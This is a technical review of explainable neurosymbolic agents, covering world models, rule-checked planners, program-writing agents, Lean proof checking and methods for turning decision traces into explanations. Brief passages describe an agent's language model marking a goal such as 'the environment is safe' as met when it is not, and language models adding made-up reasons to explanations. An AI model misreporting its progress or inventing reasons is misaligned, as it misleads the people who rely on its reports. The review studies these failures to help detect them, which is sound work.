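However, a rule of the form "if A, then B" is also true whenever A is false. In the product semantics, its degree of truth is $1 - A(1-B)$. For example, if A is "the agent tried to move right and stayed put", at 0.9, and B is "there is a wall on the right", at 0.2, the rule is only 0.28 true. Training could raise this to 0.91 by increasing B to 0.9, as intended. But it could also reach 0.92 by lowering A to 0.1, which amounts to failing to detect the agent. An encoder that detects no agent anywhere would satisfy every rule of this kind.

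Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient through A. The calculation still uses the value 0.9, but training treats it as a constant and can only change B. They also penalize values near 0 or 1 early in training, so that the encoder does not settle on its outputs too soon.

Both measures were necessary. With 3,200 recorded attempts at Two Rooms, the full method reached an F1 score of 1.00 for its concepts. The score fell to 0.25 without the blocked gradients and to 0.63 without the extra term. When either was removed, training usually got stuck before it had satisfied the constraints, so these failures were not reasoning shortcuts.

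### How well the concepts hold up over time

Andreoni and colleagues compared CGWM with two other models. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is purely neural, so they trained a separate classifier with true concept labels to test which concepts could be read from its vectors. Like CGWM, NeSy-MM has a neural encoder and symbolic rules, but it learns from randomly sampled states instead of degrees of truth. The table gives F1 scores for the two concepts that change during a game of Two Rooms, the agent's position and the door. The models were given only the first image and had to predict the later states.

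| Model | Recorded attempts | First image | After 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LeWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LeWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| NeSy-MM | 3,200 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The more impressive result is in the "first image" column, where CGWM learned nearly perfect concepts from 50 attempts and 150 yes-or-no labels. The visual task was fairly easy, because the game is simple and the encoder classifies each cell from its own 8 by 8 pixels. CGWM's perfect score after 40 steps follows almost automatically from a correct starting state, because people supplied the exact rules of the game, which has no randomness. LeWM had to learn those rules from examples, and its small errors accumulated.

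### Planning by adjusting the actions

A CGWM plan starts as a table of random numbers, with one row per step and one column per action. The program converts each row into degrees of truth for the four possible moves and applies the rules up to 40 times to predict the resulting states. It then calculates how true the statement "eventually at the goal" is and adjusts the numbers by gradient ascent to increase that value. It improves 128 plans in parallel, adding random noise to help them escape dead ends, and picks the best. The agent carries out the highest-valued move at each step without observing the game again.

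The second game, Ice Slider, is a puzzle in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge and must stop exactly on the goal. These are the percentages of test cases solved:

| Test | CGWM, Gödel planning | CGWM, product planning | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Two Rooms with a periodic door | 94.9 | 84.3 | 7.2 |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0 | 99.8 | 69.1 |
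| Ice Slider, fewest possible moves | 100.0 | 90.4 | 3.6 |

In the full version of Two Rooms, with lava, CGWM solved 96.3% of cases using Gödel planning. With three times as much lava and no retraining, it solved 88.4%, while CGWM with product planning solved 68.6% and LeWM rarely reached the goal. All these CGWM agents learned their concepts with the product semantics, because the Gödel semantics failed in training. Learning benefits from gradients that reach every step, while planning has to settle on definite moves.

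In some ways the comparison favoured LeWM. It received rewards at every step of training, about four times as many training updates, and a new image after every five moves. But CGWM had the complete rules, which probably mattered more. This advantage was especially large with the periodic door, which opens and closes at every step after the agent presses the button, and crushes anyone standing in it. The researchers gave CGWM new rules describing the door, while LeWM had never encountered one. The result shows that people can update CGWM by editing its rules, but it is little evidence of how well either model copes with an unannounced change.

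CGWM's remaining failures were mostly in cases that needed long plans. Its concepts and rules were essentially perfect, so the gradient-based search probably caused these failures. An ordinary search through the same rules could find the long plans, and the researchers used one to calculate the shortest solutions for Ice Slider. They chose gradients because they hope to add continuous quantities to the model later.

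The design also makes three strong assumptions: the environment has no randomness, a single image shows everything relevant, and the rules are complete. A kitchen robot could not rely on any of them. The researchers suggest learning missing rules from data, but warn that weaker knowledge may allow reasoning shortcuts to return.

### Household tasks with a camera

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one image shows everything. Their agent works in simulated homes, where an object may be in another room or inside a closed cupboard. A vision-language model first explores and reports what it finds. A control program accepts a claim such as "the wineglass is on the kitchen table" only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

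Planning starts once the agent has found the relevant objects. The rules are written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and list each action's conditions and effects. For example, putting a glass into a dishwasher requires the agent to be holding the glass next to an open dishwasher. A language model proposes actions word by word, but the program blocks any word that cannot lead to a currently possible action. If the dishwasher is closed, the model cannot produce "put the wineglass in the dishwasher". A tree search compares possible sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal.

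The rules also give a reason for each step. The agent opens the dishwasher because a later action requires it to be open, and picks up the glass because it must be holding the glass by then.

The table gives success rates on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. The Qwen models have 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and search, Qwen 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
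| Rules and search, Qwen 9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Rules and search, Qwen 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen 27B choosing each action directly | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash choosing each action directly | 91.0% | 50.8% |

In ALFWorld, the 27B agent solved 32.3% of tasks with the rules but no search, and 29.2% with search but no rules. In VirtualHome, where plans are shorter, it solved at least 98.5% with either one alone. The agent received its goals in symbolic form, which made the tasks easier because it did not have to translate a spoken request.

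Every plan is possible according to the rules, but Albinhassan and colleagues stress that it will work in the simulator only if the rules are accurate and the agent has identified the objects correctly. Most failures occurred because the agent had misidentified or missed objects. Averaged over the three model sizes, a wrong or incomplete starting state caused failure in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. The agent had a usable state and still missed the goal in only 1% of ALFWorld tasks. Typical errors involved small objects, such as a fork that blended into the table.

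The rules explain why the chosen plan should work, but not why the agent chose it over other plans that would also work. The search stops at the first one it finds, and the language model influences which one that is. In CGWM, the random starting numbers and noise similarly influence which plan is found.

### Learning the rules from surprises

Both of these agents start with complete rules. AGEL-Comp, which Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, tested in a role-playing game, adds rules when its predictions fail. In one example, the agent walks up to a fire to take a coin and unexpectedly loses health. It searches its memory for an occasion when the same action had the expected result. If the two situations differ in exactly one fact, such as the presence of a fire, it treats that fact as the cause. It then adds these clauses to its world model:

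```
causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X).
is_harmful(fire).
```

The second line contains the useful information, since the first is close to a definition. When a language model later proposes approaching a fire, a neural theorem prover uses the clauses to predict damage and rejects the plan. Its proofs are readable except for how it matches symbols, which depends on the similarity of learned vectors.

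AGEL-Comp completed all ten quests with each of four language models, while agents without a world model completed 63% to 87%. It succeeded on the first try in 60% of quests, compared with 3.3% for the agents without a world model. A version that checked its plans against a fixed set of rules and could not learn new ones completed 76.7% of quests, hardly better than having no world model. According to Shahid and Rothe, it kept repeating plans that were logically valid but factually wrong.

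### Asking about a different plan

A planner can also answer "Why did you do A instead of B?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as a temporary constraint. If someone asks why the agent didn't go straight to the door, the planner looks for a plan that does so. It may find none, because the door stays closed until the agent presses the button. If it finds one, the explanation can show how the two plans differ, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes.

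*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a reverse world model to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. The model generates an earlier situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a study, these explanations made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) starts from the person's model of the task. If the person does not know about the button, the agent's walking away from the door looks pointless. The agent then explains its plan by giving the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look best to that person. This works well when the person is mistaken and the agent is right, but if the agent is mistaken, the method passes its error on to the person along with a convincing argument for the plan.

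### When the model is wrong

A plan-based explanation describes the future the agent predicted, and that prediction may be wrong. Suppose CGWM met the periodic door with its original rules. It would predict that the door stays open and might give this as its reason for walking through. The explanation would be faithful, because the agent used that prediction to choose its route, but the door could still crush the agent. The same problem would arise if the encoder missed a lava cell. The agent would call its route safe, and the rules would support this, because its starting state would contain no lava on the way.

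Such an explanation is still useful because it contains predictions that someone can check. If the agent predicts an open door at step 12 and the encoder detects a closed one in the image from that step, something is wrong with the rules or the encoder. If a person looks at the image and sees that the door is closed, the encoder read that image correctly, and the mistake lies in the rules or in the encoder's reading of an earlier image. CGWM never makes this comparison during a game, since it plans once from the first image and then acts without processing another.

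## Language models that pass decisions to symbolic programs

The planners described so far depended mostly on rules that people had written in advance, but a language model can do much of that writing. It translates a request or old notes into rules, code or a formal problem. A symbolic program then works out the answer or checks what the model proposes, and returns any errors to the model for repair. People can read what the program does, but its input comes from a neural network, so its reasoning can be correct even when the request was translated badly.

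### A stopped machine

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, follow one small fictional request through all these steps. Their agent, also called OntoAct, has to get machine 2 in a factory running again. It has an old maintenance note about machine 1, which had stopped because the storage unit feeding it held no iron plates and no more were arriving. The workers refilled the storage, and the machine started again. The language model rewrites the note as a general rule:

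```
if    a machine has stopped
and   the storage that feeds it is empty
and   nothing is arriving in that storage
then  refill the storage
```

The terms in the rule come from an ontology, a vocabulary that people defined beforehand. It lists the kinds of things in the factory, the ways they can connect and the quantities the agent can measure. A program accepts the rule only if it fits this vocabulary and matches the repair in the note.

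The agent now sees that machine 2 has stopped and that its storage is empty. The model proposes the empty storage as the cause, and the program checks the rule's two conditions, each of which can be true, false or unknown. The first, that the storage is empty, is true. The second, that no plates are arriving, is unknown, so the proposal stays "open" and the model requests an inspection of the device that delivers the plates. If no plates are arriving, the program marks the proposal "confirmed" and supports refilling this storage, but not replacing it or refilling a different one. If plates are arriving, it marks the proposal "refuted", although the storage is still empty. It also marks the proposal "refuted" if the agent refills the storage and the fault remains.

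| Step | Carried out by | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the note into a rule | Language model | The rule, but not why the model kept these conditions |
| Check the rule against the vocabulary and the note | Program | Everything |
| Propose a cause | Language model | The proposal, but not why it came first |
| Compare the conditions with the readings | Program | Everything |
| Choose what to inspect | Language model | Only the choice |
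| Support or block the refill | Program | Everything |

When the agent refills the storage, the trace faithfully shows why the program supported that action: the storage was empty, nothing was arriving and an old note describes the same fault. The trace doesn't show why the model suggested the refill. The model could generate its own explanation, but that explanation may not be faithful.

### Solvers and critics

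Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, gives the symbolic program a larger role than OntoAct does. The language model only translates a reasoning problem into formal statements, and a solver derives the answer from them. If the solver cannot process the statements, the model receives the error message and tries again.

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model suggests a complete plan and external critics test it. One critic might check that each action is possible at its point in the plan, and another that the plan stays within a budget. A plan that fails goes back to the model with the reason it failed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves but are useful for suggesting plans.

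A solver's derivation shows why the answer follows from the formal statements, while a critic's approval shows only that a plan is acceptable, and many other plans might have passed the same tests. But a solver depends more heavily on the model's translation because it has nothing else to work from. If the model leaves out a necessary rule, the solver may find no answer, whereas a critic with a missing rule just accepts more plans.

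### Repairs in a simulated factory

Lee and colleagues tested OntoAct on 104 faults in simulated factories of three sizes, built in the game Factorio. The agent gets maintenance records and can inspect, wait, refill or replace. No record describes the repair it has to make. For example, one record may link a stoppage at B to a failure at A, and another a stoppage at C to a failure at B. When C stops, the agent has to trace the stoppage back to A.

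All the agents in the table used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning mode off. ReAct alternates between written thoughts and actions. IfR writes rules in English and gives the relevant ones to the model as advice. WALL-E checks proposed actions with rules written as code and with the language model's own predictions. In NeSyC, the language model writes rules and a solver uses them to plan.

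| Agent | Small factories | Medium | Large | Failed repairs per case, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.3% | 52.8% | 45.0% | 16.1 |
| IfR | 64.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17.8 |
| WALL-E | 10.7% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 14.9 |
| NeSyC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| OntoAct | 78.6% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 1.6 |

OntoAct fixed the most faults, but the large drop in failed repairs probably matters more in a real factory. Not every form of symbolic check helped, since WALL-E did worse than ReAct, which has none.

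A solver with unusable rules can fail to produce a useful plan, as NeSyC did in the small and medium factories. All 3,000 of its actions there were to wait. Of its 64 initial attempts at planning, 47 produced no plan and the other 17 produced a single "wait". Lee and colleagues rebuilt NeSyC for these tests, so the original might have done better. The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues also searched through rules, but its rules were handwritten and it solved nearly all its tasks in ALFWorld, so the search itself is not the problem. NeSyC solved 26.1% of tasks on the same simulator, although it was the only agent given the objects' locations. OntoAct solved 132 of 134 tasks and WALL-E solved 129, but OntoAct needed fewer than half as many calls to the language model.

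The third test was Mars, a survival game with altered rules, such as a plant that might no longer be safe to eat. OntoAct scored 15.9% on average, compared with 10.6% for the next best agent. When terrain, survival and crafting rules all changed at once, every agent scored below 2%, and plain ReAct did slightly better than OntoAct.

In these traces, a "confirmed" proposal is one that fits the readings, but a wrong proposal may fit them too. In the medium factories, OntoAct fixed 83% of the faults but made 2.4 failed repairs per case, so about three quarters of the repairs it carried out did not work. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent fixed every fault in the medium factories, and under a third of its repairs failed. Lee and colleagues call the verifier a step towards auditability, which is a claim about its design. They measured success, failed repairs and computation used,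 but did not test whether anyone understood the traces better.

### Behaviour written as a program

A language model can also write down an agent's entire behaviour as code. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, built ABCAgent, in which a model writes a Python program for a task and the computer runs it. One program solves a school problem about a whale with small fish, called remoras, attached to it. In shortened form, it amounts to this:

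```
remoras = 8
inches_each = 3
whale_feet = 10
answer = 100 * (remoras * inches_each / 12) / whale_feet
```

The fish add up to 20% of the whale's length. For the next problem of this kind, the agent changes the first three lines and runs the program again, so the model only has to pick out the new numbers. Before it stores a program, the agent also tries it on variants of the task. If the number of fish changes and the answer doesn't change accordingly, the agent rejects the program.

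As with Verma's racing program, reading the code gives a faithful account of what the agent did, except where the program hands a step back to a language model because that step is too hard to code. A reader can then see only that the program called the model. About 7% of the stored programs for GAIA, a set of research questions, contained such a step.

Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows the ordinary agent's cost divided by ABCAgent's, so a number above 1 means ABCAgent was cheaper.

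| Benchmark | Kind of task | Ordinary agent | ABCAgent | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions | 76.4% | 72.7% | 0.90 |
| Augmented GAIA | Variations on those questions | 59.5% | 57.1% | 1.24 |
| WorkArena L1 | Single jobs in office software | 84.9% | 62.4% | 0.41 |
| WorkArena-CF | Office jobs with loops or conditions | 58.3% | 64.3% | 1.02 |
| GSM-Symbolic | School problems with changing numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% | 6.97 |
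| $\tau^2$-bench, telecom | Customer service, solved four times out of four | 47.4% | 71.9% | 12.93 |
| $\tau^2$-bench, airline | Customer service, solved four times out of four | 58.0% | 60.0% | 5.66 |

Programs work best when similar tasks recur. In the telecom tasks, the program made the agent far more consistent. The very high cost ratio for these tasks excludes the cost of writing the program, which took about one and a half rounds of the tasks to recover.

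On WorkArena L1, where each job occurs once, ABCAgent cost more than twice as much and scored 22 points lower. Qi and colleagues treat the scores as a tie because the difference ($p = 0.041$) misses their strict threshold of 0.01. But a gap that large on only 31 tasks is poor evidence that the agents are equally good. In 14 of ABCAgent's 35 failed runs, it ordered something from a catalogue and never reached the confirmation page. Qi and colleagues suspect that its programs don't check which page they end on.

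A mistake in one program illustrates how readable the programs are. The task was to find the second-longest word on a board of letters. The comment at the top of the program describes the task correctly, but a later line sets the rank to 1, which selects the longest word. A reader can find the error by comparing the two lines, without running the code. The ordinary agent solved this task but left nothing to inspect. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown how often people would find such errors in longer programs.

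### Graphs of goals

In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) propose a Goal-Oriented Graph, which records only goals and what each one requires, rather than a full program. For example, to make a diamond axe in the game Minecraft, a player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, which require ore, a furnace and fuel. Without this structure, a language model may try to smelt a diamond instead of mining one.

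A language model built the Minecraft graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. When the agent gets a task, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the model's instructions as text. The evidence comes from an earlier study of 66 crafting tasks, with 30 attempts at each. These are the success rates for the two hardest groups of tasks:

| Language model | Gold tools | Diamond tools |
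|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 72.2% | 31.7% |
| Best agent without a goal graph, either model | 7.5% | 11.5% |

Both language models are now old, and a stronger one may have learned Minecraft's recipes well enough to depend much less on the graph. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that Minecraft is the only domain with results. The uses they describe in medicine and manufacturing are illustrations.

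Leung and colleagues argue that a path through the graph explains the agent's plan, rather than justifying it afterwards, because the agent used the graph to plan. Whether this is true depends on how strictly the agent has to follow the graph. In the strict version, a program rejects any action whose prerequisites are missing, so the graph does explain why an action was allowed. In the loose version, the graph is just text in the model's instructions. The model may follow it, ignore it or reach the same plan from memory, and the path would look the same in all three cases. Leung and colleagues did not test these explanations on people or compare them with what the model computed.

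Leung and colleagues consider a different failure the most dangerous. The language model usually judges whether a goal has been met, and it may mark "the environment is safe" as done when it isn't. Someone checking the trace would then see nothing wrong with any step. The researchers recommend requiring observed evidence for important goals, much as OntoAct takes its conditions from readings rather than from the model's output.

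### Correct reasoning about the wrong problem

The danger of mistranslation is clearest in mathematics, because the checking there is so reliable. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a program that checks proofs written as code. Before trusting Lean's result, a person has to check that the code states the intended theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example of a false Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject every attempted proof, and somebody would presumably find the mistake. A translation that is too easy to prove is harder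 to catch. For example, a version that covered only $n = 3$ would be true and far simpler to prove, and Lean would rightly accept the proof.

Agents that repair their own translations have the same weakness. The model gets an error message if the code crashes or the solver finds no answer, but not if the program runs and does the wrong thing. None of ABCAgent's 35 failures on WorkArena L1 was a crash.

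Its results on school problems give a rough measure of how often translation fails. None of the stored programs for GSM-Symbolic called a language model, and Python does the arithmetic, so nearly all of the 1.7% of wrong answers must come from badly written programs or numbers put in the wrong place. However, a right answer does not prove that the program is right. In a test on 1,000 problems, programs written for a single problem solved that problem more than 99% of the time. In a separate test, such programs solved only about 83% of other problems with the same structure, even with a language model filling in the new numbers. Some of those failures may have happened because the language model filled in the numbers incorrectly. The rest resemble reasoning shortcuts, since the program gave the right answer to the original problem without representing that problem correctly.

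Testing on variants exposes many of these errors. In office jobs that required 30 records each, ABCAgent wrote 63.9% of them correctly. Without the variant check it wrote none correctly, and one program entered the same values every time. A faulty program also tends to repeat its mistakes. Most of the wrong entries were in fields that the program got wrong in at least 80% of the records.

A related problem in large-scale mathematics is that a paper's formal code may not cover its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. This is not a rate of mistranslation, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open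 since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

Checking a formal statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and the blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof would be much weaker evidence if an error in the definitions could make the statement easier to prove.

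### Checking a proof and understanding it

If a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, its proof is an unusually complete trace. The proof contains every step, and each step follows from earlier ones, so it shows beyond reasonable doubt that the theorem holds. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error included Lean code.

Such a trace may still be useless to a reader. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that it compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reading it at one line per second would take 150 days nonstop. Although every line is symbolic and correct, the proof fails Lipton's test of simulatability about as badly as a neural network does.

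*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. They warn that a large number of results known only to be true or false could harm the development of new ideas.

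Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that groups of people can work out what an AI's proof means afterwards, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Axiom already does something like this. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), its system translates a problem into Lean and proves it, a separate checker verifies every step, and human mathematicians then add an explanation. Nguyen is right that this can work, but the medallists worry that too few people will have the time and training to do it.

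Mathematicians can explain a model's proof post hoc with little harm, because they want to know why the theorem is true, and that doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. People who question an agent, however, often want to know why it made a particular choice. If three machines have stopped and OntoAct refills the storage for machine 2 first, its trace can show that the refill was justified, but not why the model served that machine before the other two.

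## Turning a decision trace into an explanation for a person

Even a decision trace that contains every reason for an action can be a poor explanation of it. Traces are usually too long, give trivial facts as much space as decisive ones, and use the program's internal symbols. To explain the action to a person, a system has to identify what the person is asking, select the facts that answer the question, and put them into ordinary language. Each step can leave out something important, and the last can also add reasons that the agent did not use.

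### Why the trace is not enough

The NUDGE policy that Emunds and colleagues listed for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 predicates, and every rule can contribute to every action. With the usual settings, an Atari agent acts 15 times a second, so a complete trace of one minute of play would contain more than 41,000 truth values. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant to any particular question.

A much shorter trace can be just as unhelpful. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built INSIGHT, an agent whose policy is a set of equations. It plays Pong almost perfectly, with an average score of 20.9 out of 21. One equation gives a score for doing nothing, and it begins

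$$-0.56\,a_1^2 - 0.38\,a_1 a_2 - \dots$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the heights of the agent's paddle in the two oldest of the last four frames. More than twenty terms follow this pattern. Anyone with a calculator can check the result, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for staying still.

### Choosing the question

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it didn't take another road. If the other road would have taken longer, the answer is that the car took road A to save time. An explanation that compares the actual choice (the fact) with an alternative (the foil) is called contrastive.

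People also ask other kinds of questions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, interviewed future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and collected six types. When no plan exists, users ask why the task is impossible and how to make it possible. The other four types apply when a plan exists but leaves out something the user wants.

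In one example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The planner computes the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met, here dinner and the match, and the smallest sets whose removal solves the problem, here either one. If the current plan includes the match, the first result is enough to answer three types of question, with different wording but the same facts. The answer to "Why is dinner not in the plan?" is "because it conflicts with the match", the answer to "What if I insist on dinner?" is "you would miss the match", and the answer to "Can I also cook dinner?" is "no".

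### Why did you surface and not shoot?

Suppose the submarine in Seaquest has 10 out of 100 units of oxygen, with a diver above it and a shark straight ahead. The trace includes these four rules. The first two weights come from the example rules of Shindo and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| Rule | Truth of condition | Weight | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up if the oxygen is empty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
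| Go up if a diver is above | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Fire if a shark is straight ahead | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Go left if a diver is on the left | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

For simplicity, each action's score here is the support from its strongest rule, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. It goes up because that action scores 0.69 and the next-highest score is 0.40.

If someone asks "Why did you surface and not shoot?", the program can remove one reason at a time and check whether the choice changes. Without the oxygen rule, surfacing scores only 0.38, so the agent shoots instead. Removing the diver rule doesn't change the choice. The answer should therefore include the oxygen but can leave out the diver, although both supported surfacing. It should probably also mention the shark, since the listener may otherwise think the agent had not detected it.

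This test can fail to explain why the submarine went up and not left. Either "up" rule alone is enough to beat 0.04, so removing them one at a time doesn't change the decision, and the test finds no reason. The program has to detect that each rule was sufficient and give at least one of them as the reason.

To answer "What if you had had more oxygen?", the program can change the oxygen level and run the rules again. With the `is_empty` curve from the beginning of this report, the agent would have fired at any level above about 24. The final answer might be "I surfaced instead of shooting the shark because my oxygen was down to 10. With more than about 24, I would have fired." Translating `is_empty` literally would have given "because my oxygen was empty", which is false.

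### Beliefs, goals and preferences

People usually explain their own choices by what they believed, wanted and preferred. *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems* (Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planning agent can justify any action similarly, by sharing its view of the world, its goals and its plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for doing so. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a design in which programmers write a tree of an agent's goals and the possible ways of reaching each one.

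In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get some from the kitchen with a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. It picks up its own card. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
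- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm keeps only two reasons, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred it. It drops the other reasons because they apply equally to both cards. If the person names no alternative, the algorithm keeps every reason that would matter for at least one possible alternative.

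Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became. But such an explanation includes only the agent's preference for its own card, not the reason for that preference.

### Filling in a template

The simplest way to word the selected facts is to insert them into a sentence that a person wrote in advance. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes a system that does this, eSEC-LAM, which identifies what people are doing with their hands in videos and predicts their next step. The system does not act itself, though a robot could use its design.

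Pretrained vision models find the hands and objects. Fixed geometric rules then determine which of them are touching, their relative positions and how they are moving, and give each relation a confidence between 0 and 1. Every possible action, such as grasping or pouring, has a list of conditions. Its score is the sum of the confidences of the conditions that hold, divided by the total number of conditions. If two of three conditions hold, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.7/3, or 0.57.

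To explain the chosen action, eSEC-LAM selects the events that did most to satisfy the action's conditions and inserts them into that action's template. For a grasp, the explanation is roughly "the hand approached the object and touched it", with references to the relevant events. The main advantage of a template is that it can't add a made-up reason. However, eSEC-LAM selects only evidence in favour of the action, so the explanation would omit the third condition in the example, which failed.

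The sentence will also be worded just as confidently when the system is wrong. On a set of kitchen videos, eSEC-LAM identified the right action 42.5% of the time, so more than half of its explanations there would justify a wrong answer. Ziaeetabar notes that perception errors show up in the trace, which helps developers find them. A user who reads only the sentence would have to compare it with the video to find them. Ziaeetabar judged the explanations by looking at examples, not by testing them on users.

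### Showing the agent's working

*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) presents two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, that look for a man's lost keys. Panels on the screen show how each robot interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and what it is "thinking". The robots reason in a formal language, and the program translates their reasoning into English for the panels. For example, the panels show that the ground vehicle asks where the man last saw his keys because its search plan requires it to know this. The wording also depends on the listener. When the vehicle finds the keys, it gives the drone their compass direction from the couch but tells the man that they are behind the couch.

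Nirenburg and colleagues hold that generative AI is unexplainable and will remain so. They would therefore use handwritten knowledge for decisions and machine learning only where nobody needs an explanation, such as for moving a robot's arm. This division works well for the question about the keys. But their panels don't show how the robots move or search a room, and someone might well ask why the drone flew past the keys without noticing them. Their claim that generative AI will remain unexplainable is also much stronger than their evidence. They show that many current explanations of neural networks are unfaithful rationalizations, but not that better ones are impossible.

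### Letting a language model do the wording

INSIGHT, the agent with the Pong equations, uses GPT-4 to explain them. For a single decision, GPT-4 receives a description of the game, the equations, the positions of the ball and paddles, the chosen action, and gradients that show how strongly each position affected that action's probability. When Luo and colleagues only gave it the equations, it responded that the policy was complex. They got better answers by having it work from the inputs to the intermediate quantities and then to the actions, and by giving it rules such as basing every statement on the equations.

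One explanation showed that the agent's choice depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, which suggests that the agent had learned to exploit the opponent's fixed way of playing. A person could have found this in the equations, but it would have taken a lot of patience.

The explanations also contained mistakes. GPT-4 wrote that the agent was less likely to go up when its paddle was already rising. This followed from one intermediate quantity, but a second quantity also depended on the paddle, and that quantity's effect was hard to determine. Another explanation gave the wrong direction for the paddle's movement, possibly because the detected positions were unstable. Luo and colleagues left measuring the explanations' quality to future work, so it is unknown how common such mistakes are.

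### Checking the wording against the trace

Suppose a language model rewrites the Seaquest trace as "I went up to get air and collect the diver before dealing with the shark." Getting air was the decisive reason. The diver is in the trace, but it did not determine the choice between surfacing and shooting. "Before dealing with the shark" describes a plan, and the rules contain no plans. The model made this part up, and it is hard to notice because it sounds sensible.

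A program can catch much of this if the language model has to list, in the trace's own symbols, the facts behind each sentence. The program can then check that every listed fact was true in the trace and that no decisive fact is missing. It can also set each stated reason to false and run the policy again, as in the example above. Words such as "before" and "in order to" need a separate check, because they can imply a plan or purpose that the listed facts don't include.

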